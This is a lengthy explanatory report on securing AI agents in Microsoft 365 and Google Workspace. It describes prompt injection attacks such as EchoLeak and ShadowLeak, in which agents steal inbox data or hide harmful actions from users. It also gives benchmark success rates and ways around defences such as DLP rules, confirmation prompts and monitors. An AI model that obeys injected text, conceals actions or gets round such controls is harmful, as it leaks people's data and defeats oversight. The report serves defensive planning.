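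The researchers belong to the team that found EchoLeak and now work for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that "too little progress has been made". Cato has a commercial reason to say so, but the series of fixes supports the criticism, because each one stopped a working attack without changing how Copilot reads email.

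Customers may also be unable to see data leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. An email caused the tool to collect data from the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and device records might have contained no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

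Separating trusted from untrusted content would address an earlier step. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot never place outside email directly alongside internal documents, and that it mark outside text so the model does not follow commands in it. Marking alone works only if the model follows it, and the Claude add-ins did not reliably follow the limits written into their standing instructions. Reddy and Gujral also propose access rules based on where content came from, which are stronger because software can enforce them. For example, after Copilot reads a supplier's email, the software could block it from fetching salary files until the employee starts a new request.

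### Keeping outside email out of Copilot's answers

Microsoft now offers a simple form of separation. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a DLP rule, off by default, that stops Copilot from citing, summarising or grounding its answers in emails from outside the organisation. The public preview began in June 2026. Microsoft has postponed general availability, most recently on 6 November, and now plans it for June 2027.

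In Purview, an administrator can create a DLP policy that blocks Copilot from using external emails as a knowledge source (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The administrator selects the Copilot location, chooses which employees the policy covers and sets the condition "Email is received from People outside the organization". Microsoft (2026) says the rule also covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Copilot.

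The rule compares the sender's domain with the tenant's accepted domains, which are the domains the tenant uses for its own email. Because the rule does not inspect the message, an attacker cannot get past it by rewording an injection, as they might with a filter. If the rule had existed in early 2025 and worked as described, it would have kept the EchoLeak email away from the model.

Untrusted text can still reach Copilot in other ways. If a colleague forwards an outside email, the new message has an internal sender, so the rule would probably let Copilot use it. The same applies if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. Microsoft's notice covers emails but does not mention shared files or calendar invitations. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live channel into a Copilot conversation, allowing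 them to send prompts and read the answers.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also excludes emails that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so an employee who repeats last week's question may get a different answer. Copilot also treats email from a sister company's tenant as external, even when the tenants have a formal trust arrangement.

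This makes the rule disruptive for people who work mainly with outsiders. A buyer could no longer ask Copilot what a supplier had offered, unless the offer was also in a file or an internal email. Office 365 for IT Pros therefore suggests using an administrative unit (a defined set of accounts) to apply the rule only to likely targets such as executives. Microsoft said in April 2026 that the Copilot location did not support administrative units, but an administrator can select the employees directly in the policy, as Asböck describes.

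A company could start with employees who can open the most confidential files and rarely need Copilot's help with external email. An executive assistant who spends the day arranging meetings with other companies would probably lose too much of that help.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run with AI companies and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, covering office-style tools, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline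 as read and left it out of the summary.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacking model wrote new injections for each of 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts at each. Many of its injections looked like routine business information. For example, a note in a customer's record gave a false address for sending account summaries, and the agent emailed the summary there.

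*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, ran older and newer models on 40 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with repeated attacks and published the results in February, as VentureBeat reported. The tests measured success in different ways:

| Test | What one result represents | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | One attempt by a person | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
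| Dingeto and Leeney | One scenario, with up to five attempts | 32% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 81% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| *INFUSE* | One run of a task under attack | 15.4% or 19.6% on average, depending on the method of judging |
| VentureBeat, on Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat, on the same setup | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |

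These figures are not comparable enough to average. Dingeto and Leeney selected scenarios that had already worked against a smaller Claude model and counted partial successes, so they describe their rates as an upper limit. Attackers in the competition had unusual help because they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the competition also counted every failed attempt, including beginners' attempts, which lowers its rate.

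A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, whereas independent attempts at the same rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some situations evidently resist repeated attacks much better than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

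Dingeto and Leeney also tested a defence, a small model trained to block suspicious text before the agent reads it. It reduced attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three vulnerable models and blocked no legitimate content from real runs. The improvement held for services and attacking models left out of its training. But the researchers were testing their own filter, and it relies partly on recurring features such as fake audit notes, which an attacker could learn to avoid. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to a defence beat systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Willison objects similarly to products advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

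Users can also help by wording their requests narrowly. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests, two types of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time when the user set an explicit limit, such as asking the agent to update only a description. An employee who asks an agent to "deal with" a supplier's email is more exposed to injection than one who asks for a list of the dates in it.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. An analysis by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the company's new model as its most robust so far on an outside test. Cowork has since gained newer models, so a company should not assume that these rates still apply.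 The competition may provide more recent figures, since its organisers had repeated it several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### When people tire of confirming

Confirmation works best when the preview makes the problem obvious. An employee who asked for a reply to one supplier may notice that the draft is addressed to someone else. A confidential price in the fourth paragraph of a correctly addressed email is harder to spot. Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee only asked a question and the app loaded the image automatically.

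Each extra request for approval also takes time and makes users more likely to approve the next one without reading it. Suppliers have responded by requesting approval less often. Cowork lets users skip later approvals for similar actions. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which approves many actions without asking, the default in its coding tool for several plans. The attack tests described above measured how models behave, not how often a tired employee would approve a harmful action.

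A company can keep confirmation prompts useful by reserving them for actions that send data outside the company or are hard to undo. If an add-in asked before every file edit, people would learn to approve without reading, especially since they can usually restore an earlier version. An email to a new outside recipient should require confirmation each time, even if the employee has already approved a dozen others that morning.

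## Identities, inventories and risk limits for agents

When an agent processes invoices overnight, there is nobody to answer a confirmation prompt, so the company has to set the agent's limits in advance and be able to check later what it did. Both tasks are harder if the agent works under an employee's sign-in. If the agent deletes files from a shared folder, the log may list the employee as the person who deleted them. A rule that blocks the agent from payroll files would also block the employee, because both use the same account.

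OAuth only partly solves the problem of telling an agent's actions from its user's. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that when an agent acts for a signed-in user, its access token represents the user but also identifies the agent. An investigator can tell the two apart if the log records both. When an agent operates the employee's own browser session, the log may not identify the agent.

### Three ways to identify an agent

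| Design | Whose access the agent has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow the user's identity | The user's | Access rules treat the agent and the user alike |
| Use a service account | Whatever an administrator gave the account | Several programs may share it, and often nobody is responsible for it |
| Give the agent its own identity and a responsible person | Whatever the company gave that agent | Someone has to look after every identity |

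Borrowing the user's access suits an assistant that answers that user's questions, because the assistant cannot open anything the user cannot. It suits scheduled work less well, because the agent depends on a stored token and on the employee keeping the same job and access.

A service account is one that an administrator creates for a program instead of a person. Companies have long used service accounts for backups and similar jobs. These accounts keep working when employees leave, but their passwords or keys may be years old. If several programs share an account, the log does not show which one acted.

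When an agent has its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's, the log shows which actions were the agent's, and the company can write rules for that agent alone. But the agent is no longer limited to what the employee using it can open. If an invoice agent can open every supplier contract, an employee who cannot open them may be able to learn what they say by asking the agent. The company therefore has to control who can use the agent as well as what the agent can reach.

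### The Agent 365 registry

Microsoft's version of the third design starts with an inventory. Agent 365, its service for managing agents, became generally available on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says administrators previously had to look for agents in several consoles, including Entra and the Microsoft 365 admin center. The Agent 365 registry puts the agents in one list.

Microsoft says the list covers agents built on its own platforms, agents from partner companies, and agents that customers register themselves. Administrators can also set rules that expire inactive agents, flag those without an owner or block risky ones.

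An administrator connects a partner platform once, and Agent 365 then copies in its agents. A company whose sales team builds agents in Salesforce and whose data team builds them in Databricks can see both sets, along with each agent's owner and tools. Some platforms also supply a record of what each agent did. Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That figure counts registrations, so it does not show how many agents are still running or how many have someone looking after them.

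### Entra identities and the people responsible

Each agent can also have an identity in Entra. Setting one up involves up to three objects:

1. A blueprint defines the configuration for a class of agents, such as all those that handle invoices.
2. Each agent gets an agent identity derived from that blueprint.
3. If the agent needs a mailbox or a place in Teams chats, an administrator also creates a user account and links it to the agent identity.

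People can hold three kinds of responsibility for an agent. The table follows the September 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation for its China cloud:

| Role | Typical holder | What the holder can do | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer or IT specialist | Change settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, disable or permanently delete the agent's identity | No |
| Sponsor | Team leader or product manager | Request access for the agent, decide whether the company still needs it, disable its identity or delete it recoverably | Yes, when someone creates the identity |
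| Manager | The person the agent reports to in the directory | Request access for the agent's user account | No |

An agent can therefore have a sponsor who can stop it but nobody assigned to repair it. The documentation is also inconsistent about whether a sponsor can turn a disabled agent back on, so a company should test this before an emergency.

If nobody names a sponsor, the employee who creates the agent usually becomes one. A group can also be a sponsor, so the agent still has one if an employee leaves. Entra accepts Microsoft 365 groups for this, but not ordinary security groups with manually assigned members.

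In November Microsoft extended these identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including Google's, Salesforce's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It expected to complete the rollout in December.

### Conditional Access for agents

An agent needs an access token from Entra before it can open a SharePoint file or call an MCP server that Entra protects. Conditional Access is the set of rules Entra applies before issuing that token. A company might use these rules to require a second authentication factor before an employee lets an agent read email, or to refuse tokens to any agent that Entra rates as high-risk.

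The administrator has to write the rule for the right identity:

| How the agent works | Example | Identity the rule applies to |
|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in user | Reads the user's email on request | The user |
| Under its own identity | Sends a daily report | The agent identity |
| Through its own user account | Has a mailbox and takes part in chats | The agent's user account |

Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* warns that a rule for agent identities does not cover agents' user accounts, and vice versa. A company that gives its invoice agent a mailbox may therefore need two rules for that agent.

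To allow only approved agents, an administrator creates a rule that blocks all agents and exempts the approved ones, individually or by blueprint. Microsoft recommends starting in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked. Administrators can also label agents and resources, for example as "finance", and write one rule for everything with that label.

As of June, Microsoft listed several gaps:

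- Rules for "all users" did not include agents' user accounts.
- Administrators could not include or exclude those accounts through group membership.
- Conditional Access did not apply in tenants that used security defaults, Microsoft's basic package of sign-in protections.
- An agent that used an API key, a fixed code that identifies a program to a service, bypassed Entra and all its rules.

The API key gap matters most for agents that work with older finance or sales systems, many of which accept such keys. Another limit is that Entra checks the rules when it issues or refreshes a token, so an agent that already has a token may keep working until that token expires. Some services can react sooner to particular events.

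### Cutting access as risk rises

A fixed rule cannot respond when an approved agent starts behaving oddly. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your frontier transformation* (March 2026) described three separate assessments of agents. The security product Defender looked for signs that an attacker had compromised the agent, Entra for unusual sign-ins, and Purview for risky handling of data.

On 19 October Microsoft announced a combined score called Dynamic Agent Risk. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, reported that the score updates continuously and rises when an agent departs from what its user or organisation intended. A second feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, tightens the agent's access in response. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and Riley describe these measures:

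- Remove the agent's ability to change anything, but let it keep reading.
- Limit the data, services and network routes it can use.
- End temporary access early.
- Hold high-impact actions until a verified person approves them.
- Isolate the agent or shut it down.

For example, if an invoice agent that normally opens 50 invoices a night began searching HR files, the company might first remove its ability to prepare payments. Removing write access lets the agent continue some of its work while somebody investigates. It does less to prevent data theft, because the agent can still read files, which is the first step in stealing data.

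The score is accompanied by Dynamic Permissions and Guardian Agents. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access one task needs and withdraws it when the task ends. The agent can never have more authority than the person it works for. That limit would address the invoice agent that reveals contracts to employees who cannot open them. Guardian Agents investigate changes in risk and can contain another agent without human approval, under a policy that people set. They may have to examine text that an attacker wrote, so a buyer should ask how Microsoft protects them against prompt injection.

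*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented the controls as part of Microsoft 365 E7, an expensive licence, and Project Perception, Microsoft's agent-based security system. The controls are based on the idea that a company should not rely on the model to restrain itself. Riley quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wrote that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least". The Pluto Security tests of the Claude add-ins support this view, since a limit written only into the model's instructions did not hold.

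In October the controls were in private preview, according to a GeekWire report cited by Digital Matters. On 17 November Microsoft moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview, with the score visible in the admin center, Defender, Entra and Purview. The same day, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview extending Privileged Identity Management, its service for temporary administrator powers, to agents.

### Whether the score catches harmful behaviour

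Microsoft's descriptions explain what goes into the score, but they do not establish how often it catches harmful agents or restricts harmless ones. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* states that "legitimate agents are unaffected" by an earlier risk-based rule, which could be true only if the detection never raised a false alarm.

False alarms matter because harmful agents are probably rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and 10 are harmful. A score that flagged 90% of the harmful agents and 2% of the others would flag 9 harmful agents and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the flagged agents would be harmful, and the company would interrupt about 200 useful agents to find those 9.

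The score may also miss an attack that resembles normal work. A forged invoice could list a new bank account for a supplier. The agent would read the invoice, update the supplier's record and prepare a payment, as it does every night. A single payment might go through before any unusual activity had accumulated.

A convincing independent test would run agents on realistic work, add attacks the testers had not shown Microsoft, and count the harmful actions the agents completed before the score changed. It would also count interruptions to agents that had done nothing wrong. A company should ask Microsoft for such results before it lets the score replace human approval for payments.

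### Agents on employees' computers

Some agents run on an employee's computer instead of in a cloud service. Many are coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but they can often read local files, including documents that OneDrive has copied to the machine. They don't have to be installed through the office suite.

In May, Microsoft's first tools for finding and blocking local agents started with an agent called OpenClaw. By October, according to Riley, Microsoft had added 35 types of agent, bringing the total it could detect to 60. Digital Matters listed detection as live on Windows and in preview on Macs. Microsoft also announced that it was extending Entra identities to local agents, including unknown ones that its sensors find.

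Nair (2026) explains in *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* how to see local AI agents in the admin centre. The company must have enrolled its Windows computers in Intune, Microsoft's device management service, and opted in to Microsoft's Frontier preview programme. An administrator then opens Agent 365, selects "All Agents" and chooses "Local Agents". Selecting an agent, such as Claude Code, shows which computers have it and which tools it is connected to.

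Finding an agent is much easier than blocking it. Nair's table lists 23 tools that administrators can detect, of which they can block only seven:

| Can detect and block | Can detect but not block |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
| Extensions for the VS Code editor: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cline and Roo Code | Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's app and command-line tool, Windsurf and 10 others |

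Blocking the Claude Code extension does not stop employees from running Claude Code itself. Allowing only trusted applications to run, as the NCSC advises in its guidance on malware, may work better.

Once a company has found a risky local agent, it needs a way to restrict the agent without locking out the employee. Microsoft announced controls for this at Ignite in November.

### What an inventory cannot see

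The registry lists only agents that Microsoft's platforms report, that a connected platform supplies, that someone registers or that a sensor detects. An agent may therefore be missing if an employee runs it on a home computer or on a company laptop not enrolled in Intune, or if a team builds it on a platform that the administrator has not connected.

The registry also records little about what an agent does. According to Nair, a company needs Microsoft's Global Secure Access service on the enrolled computers to see local agents' network requests and the data they send and receive. An agent that signs in with an employee's password may look like the employee in every record.

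Sign-in logs can help check the registry. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes filters that separate sign-ins by agent identities and agents' user accounts from other sign-ins. An administrator could compare the results with the registry and investigate any agent that appears in only one. The comparison would still miss agents that use API keys or a person's account.

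### Google's coworker agents

The Gemini agent that Kurian introduced in October 2026 works for the person using it. Google also announced coworker agents, which each have their own email address, calendar and directory entry, similar to Microsoft's design for agents with user accounts.

It is unclear whether customers could use coworker agents by early December 2026, so a company should check with Google that its edition has them before making plans that depend on them.

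The design makes agents easier to control. Colleagues can share one folder with a coworker agent instead of letting it use everything its creator can open, and the agent's calendar entries and emails can carry its own name. But an email address also lets strangers send the agent text directly, including prompt injections. If the agent does not need mail from outside, the company should restrict which senders can reach it.

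Administrators should also find out whether a coworker agent gets access to files shared with the whole company as soon as it joins the directory. If it does, the agent would start with access to overshared files, as a new employee does. Google's answers on who is responsible for each agent, and what happens when that person leaves, would show how complete the design is.

### When an invoice agent's owner leaves

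Dana works in accounts and has built an agent that reads invoices from a shared mailbox each night, compares them with purchase orders and prepares payments. She leaves the company on Friday.

If the agent uses Dana's identity, it should stop when she leaves and IT closes her account, so suppliers do not get paid. IT may be tempted to keep the account open, which leaves a former employee's access in place. If the agent uses a service account, the payments continue, but Dana may still know the password, and perhaps nobody has taken over her role.

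An agent with an Entra agent identity also keeps working after its sponsor leaves, and the company needs a new sponsor for it. Sources differ on how the new sponsor is assigned. According to *Manage agent identities in your organization*, Entra automatically gives the role to the departing sponsor's manager. Microsoft's deployment guidance adds that, without further setup, Entra does not notify the manager of the new responsibility, and the agent keeps its permissions. But Simform, a technology services company, concludes from the more detailed documentation that the transfer happens only if an administrator has set up a task for it.

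Two Microsoft pages support the claim that the transfer is automatic, but Microsoft also provides a task that makes the transfer, which would be unnecessary if the automatic one always worked. A company can check what happens in its own tenant by using a test employee and a harmless agent.

It is safer to set up the tasks in either case. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered three of them in Entra's workflows for people who change jobs or leave: an email to the manager, an email to any cosponsors, and the transfer itself. Dana's manager would then have to do several things that no workflow can do:

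1. Find out what the agent does and whether the company still needs it.
2. Check whether it has more access than the job requires.
3. Appoint a technical owner, if Dana was the only one.
4. Have IT replace any API key that Dana knew, such as one for the payment system.

The options for reassigning an agent that has no valid owner depend partly on the tool used to build it. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (2026) describes a rule that finds such agents made with Agent Builder and assigns them in bulk to the former owner's manager. The rule does not cover agents made with other tools. According to Microsoft, administrators can also assign a new owner by hand in the admin center.

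If the accounts team's Microsoft 365 group had been a sponsor from the start, much of this would have been avoided. The team would still have had the authority to disable the agent on the Monday after Dana left, though someone on the team would also have needed to know how it worked.

### Which functions need a premium licence

Microsoft's licence terms changed during 2026. In June its documentation described enforcement of the Agent 365 licence for Conditional Access as "coming soon". On 7 August, as *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) records, Microsoft replaced a similar phrase with a plain requirement. The table combines the latest dated terms from Microsoft, Digital Matters and Nair:

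| Function | Licence | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent registry | Included in Microsoft 365 Business plans | October |
| Entra agent identities | Available to all Entra customers | May |
| Workflows for departing sponsors | Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E5 | May |
| Conditional Access for agents | Agent 365, plus Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3 | September |
| Conditional Access based on agent risk | Agent 365, plus Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5 | September |
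| October's dynamic risk controls | Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 | October |
| Detection of local agents | Microsoft 365 E3, with the Frontier preview | November |
| Network activity of local agents | Entra Internet Access, Entra Suite or Microsoft 365 E7 | November |

Purview's insider-risk policies for agents also require E7 or Agent 365, according to Microsoft.

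Digital Matters put the price of E7 at $99 per user per month, which is more than most small organisations are likely to pay for risk scoring. These organisations can still use the basic registry to list their agents and give each agent identity a sponsor, but without the Agent 365 licence they cannot use Conditional Access to refuse tokens to all unapproved agents.

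## Google's requirement that outside agents use its own access tools

From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require outside agents to reach Gmail, Drive and other Workspace services through access tools that Google supplies. This adds a control when an agent requests a specific action, such as sending an email. Conditional Access applies earlier, controlling whether an agent gets a token, but an agent with a valid token can use it for anything the token's scopes allow.

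### How a tool call differs from an ordinary request

Most connected apps use a REST API, a programming interface in which each web request performs one operation, such as fetching a message. The developer writes these requests into the app, so its behaviour is fairly predictable. An agent is less predictable because a model chooses the steps.

MCP gives the model a fixed menu to choose from. Anthropic originally developed the standard, and other AI companies have since adopted it, according to The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use*. The agent's software, called the client, connects to a server that offers tools:

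1. The client asks the server what tools it has, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs.
2. The client passes this list to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which carries it out or refuses.
5. The client adds the result to the conversation, and the model decides what to do next.

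Whoever runs the server decides which tools exist and can set different rules for each. A tool that reads an email might run immediately, while one that sends an email might require the user's approval, write a log entry, or be blocked by an administrator.

A REST API can also log and refuse requests, but it lacks a standard way to stop and ask the user a question, which MCP provides through elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes two modes. In form mode, the client shows the user the server's question and returns the answer. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page so that sensitive information does not pass through the client.

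### What Google announced on 24 November 2026

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced that two access tools were generally available. The Workspace MCP servers run on Google's computers and cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. The Workspace CLI is a command-line tool for agents that run in a developer's terminal or a similar local environment.

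Google also published the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, an addition to the terms that developers accept when they use its programming interfaces. The main dates are:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | Google previews a Gmail MCP server that can read email, create drafts and apply labels |
| 24 November 2026 | The servers and command-line tool become generally available, with two usage tiers |
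| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use Google's access tools |
| 1 April 2027 | Google starts charging projects on the higher tier |

*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the main clause, which applies to any access tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or that uses an AI model, and requires such tools to use "a Google MCP". The command-line tool also meets the requirement, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* (Faisal, 2026).

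Agents will still be able to call Google's REST APIs directly, according to the article, although Faisal's introduction to it says that Google is shutting off this access. Google will hold those agents to the limits of its free Standard tier, even if their developers have paid for more. The developers will also be breaching Google's terms, which allow it to restrict the tool's access or suspend their accounts.

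The Addendum also limits what developers may do with Workspace data. According to Smith:

- They may process the data only for active tasks that the user has authorised, and must delete it when the user disconnects.
- Google can impose a 30-day limit on keeping certain material derived from the data, such as search indexes, user profiles and an assistant's memory.
- They may not use the data to train, fine-tune or evaluate models, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.

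The deletion rule may require changes to existing products. ChatGPT, for example, keeps chats and saved memories after a user disconnects Google Drive, so a company should ask OpenAI how it will apply the rule to that data. Under the 30-day limit, an assistant that stores information from last year's contracts might have to rebuild its index every month.

These limits are contractual. Google can't easily see what a developer keeps on its own servers, so a company should put the same limits in its contract with the agent's supplier.

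### Replying to an email by each route

Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether a delivery can move to Thursday, and an employee tells an agent to reply. The employee has granted the agent `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, the two Gmail scopes in Google's setup guide as of 23 November. On the REST API, `gmail.compose` allows both drafting and sending.

| Step | Gmail REST API | Gmail MCP server |
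|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's email | The agent requests messages directly | The agent calls `search_threads`, then `get_thread` |
| Prepare the reply | The agent creates a draft or goes straight to sending | The agent calls `create_draft` or one of the newer sending tools |
| Ask the employee | Only if the agent's developer built in a confirmation | The employee reviews the draft in Gmail, or the server asks for confirmation of a sensitive action |
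| Send the reply | The agent sends it to any address | The employee sends the draft, or the agent sends the reply after confirmation |

Suppose the supplier's email contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to copy the reply, with the company's price list, to another address. Through the REST API, the agent could send it without the employee seeing it. If the agent can only create a draft, the employee has a chance to notice the extra recipient. With a sending tool, the result depends on whether the confirmation shows the recipients and the text, and whether the employee reads them.

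The confirmation also depends on the client, which is the agent's own software. According to Google's guide, the servers use form elicitation, so the employee's answer reaches Google through the client. A client that approved everything automatically could bypass the check, and Google's server might be unable to detect this. URL mode would be harder to bypass because the employee would answer on a page outside the client.

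Someone who steals an agent's token could probably also avoid the server's confirmation by sending email through the REST API. The scopes in Google's guide are ordinary Gmail scopes, and the REST API will keep working for agents after February. The server's controls work best against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent still has only the tools its software gives it.

### Whether the Gmail server can send email

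Early reports said that most developers' agents would be unable to send email through the Gmail server. On 26 November, Smith quoted a Google page that said the tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts required "partner access". Anthropic's Google Workspace connector already advertised sending, so Claude could send replies that an independent developer's agent could only draft.

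The documentation changed almost immediately. Kowalski (2026), in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations*, reported on 27 November that the Gmail server's tools now included sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox operations. The statement that only partners can send is therefore out of date. Documentation sometimes describes features before they are available, so a developer should test the sending tools before giving up an existing connection to the REST API.

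The change also shows how quickly an approved server can gain new powers. A company might have approved the Gmail server on 24 November because it could only create drafts, but three days later the server could do more. Agents discover tools as they run, which Google presents as an advantage because they benefit from improvements automatically. But if an agent already holds a scope that a new tool accepts, it may start using that tool without further approval from the administrator.

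Other functions were still missing when Smith compared the servers with the REST APIs:

| Server | Missing functions, as of 26 November |
|---|---|
| Gmail | Filters, settings, attachment downloads, drafts with attachments |
| Drive | Moving, renaming, sharing and deleting files, comments |
| Calendar | Creating and sharing calendars, settings |
| Chat | Managing spaces |

Some of these gaps make an agent safer. An agent that can't share a Drive file can't be tricked into making a salary spreadsheet public through that server. But the gaps also prevent the agent from putting a finished report in the right folder or sharing it with the team.

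### Rules an administrator can set

A scope such as `gmail.compose` covers several actions, so an administrator can't use it on the REST API to let an agent write drafts but never send them. Rules for individual tools could allow `create_draft` and block the sending tools.

Some AI suppliers already offer such rules for their own products, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's Google Drive actions. But a rule on Google's server covers every agent that connects to it, whichever company made the agent.

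In its November announcement, Google promised audit logging and expanded administrator controls over agents. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented the servers alongside Agent Gateway, a Google Cloud product, as a way to apply the same security controls to different agents. Before relying on these controls, an administrator should check whether a policy in the company's own console applies to one tool, a whole server or an entire agent. A simple test is to forbid sending, ask the agent to send a harmless message, and look for the refusal in the log.

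The servers use OAuth, so Google's older app access settings remain relevant. Agents also inherit the user's file permissions. When a server rejects an agent, Google advises the developer to ask an administrator to check the OAuth log events in the security investigation tool.

### How Google recognises an agent

Google relies first on developers to declare that their app is an AI agent. When they register an app, they create an OAuth client, which is the app's identity in Google's sign-in system. The client's settings now include a checkbox labelled "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". The MCP servers reject requests made on a user's behalf if this box is not checked.

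If a product has both ordinary features and an agent, Google tells the developer to create a separate client for the agent. This could let administrators approve a project-tracking app's ordinary client, for example, but refuse the one for its new agent. With a single client, they would have to accept or refuse both.

Service accounts are an exception because they don't have the checkbox. Some companies use domain-wide delegation, which lets a service account act as any user in the organisation, within scopes that an administrator has approved. The MCP servers accept these accounts without a declaration, but Google says the servers still require human confirmation for sensitive actions. An invoice agent that runs this way overnight may therefore stop until somebody confirms an action.

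The declaration keeps undeclared agents out of the MCP servers, but it does not stop them from using the REST APIs directly, which the new rule is meant to prevent. If a developer leaves the box unticked and keeps using a REST API, the agent looks like an ordinary app. The Addendum forbids disguising an agent in this way, but Google has to discover the disguise before it can act.

Google could look for unusual patterns in the requests, which might reveal an agent that reads thousands of files for no obvious reason, but an agent that answers ten emails a day would look much like a conventional email program. An agent that operates Gmail through the employee's browser would not need an OAuth client.

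The definition is also broad. Smith thinks it plausibly covers a personal script that sends the contents of an inbox to a language model, and notes that Google has not addressed hobby use. The requirement does not affect software without AI, such as a nightly backup. Products in between, such as a customer database that uses a model only to sort incoming messages, will be harder to classify.

Throttling is unlikely to deter a small agent that stays on the REST API. As of 24 November, Google's Drive limits allow a project on the Standard tier 1,000,000 quota units a minute, and downloading a file uses 200. That allows 5,000 downloads a minute, far more than an agent working for one department would normally need. Companies that want to keep undeclared agents out should therefore block unconfigured apps themselves rather than rely on Google's rule.

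### The dispute over cost and control

The announcement angered some business customers and developers, who complained that it could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. They object to the price, the missing functions and the advantage Google may gain over its competitors.

Google argues that REST APIs suit programs with predictable behaviour, while agents need tools designed for them. With its own servers, Google can confirm risky actions, keep logs and give administrators one place to set rules. It can also send the agent a summary instead of the raw data, which lowers the agent's costs and may reduce how much company text leaves Workspace. Google says its built-in protections will also simplify the security reviews that developers' apps have to pass.

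The safety argument is convincing for actions such as sending email, because independent developers have built confirmations of very different quality, or none, and a company can't inspect them all. The argument is weaker for reading a file, because the MCP server returns the same kind of information as the REST API and Google's examples include no confirmation.

Pricing is harder to justify on safety grounds, because the safer route can be the more expensive one. The two routes compare as follows for Google Drive:

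| | Drive REST API | Drive MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tier | Free, with limits per minute | Free, up to 5,000 calls a day per project |
| More capacity for a company's internal tools | Available on request without joining the paid tier | Requires the paid tier |
| Paid tier from 1 April 2027 | Charges begin after a large daily allowance | Charges begin with the first call |

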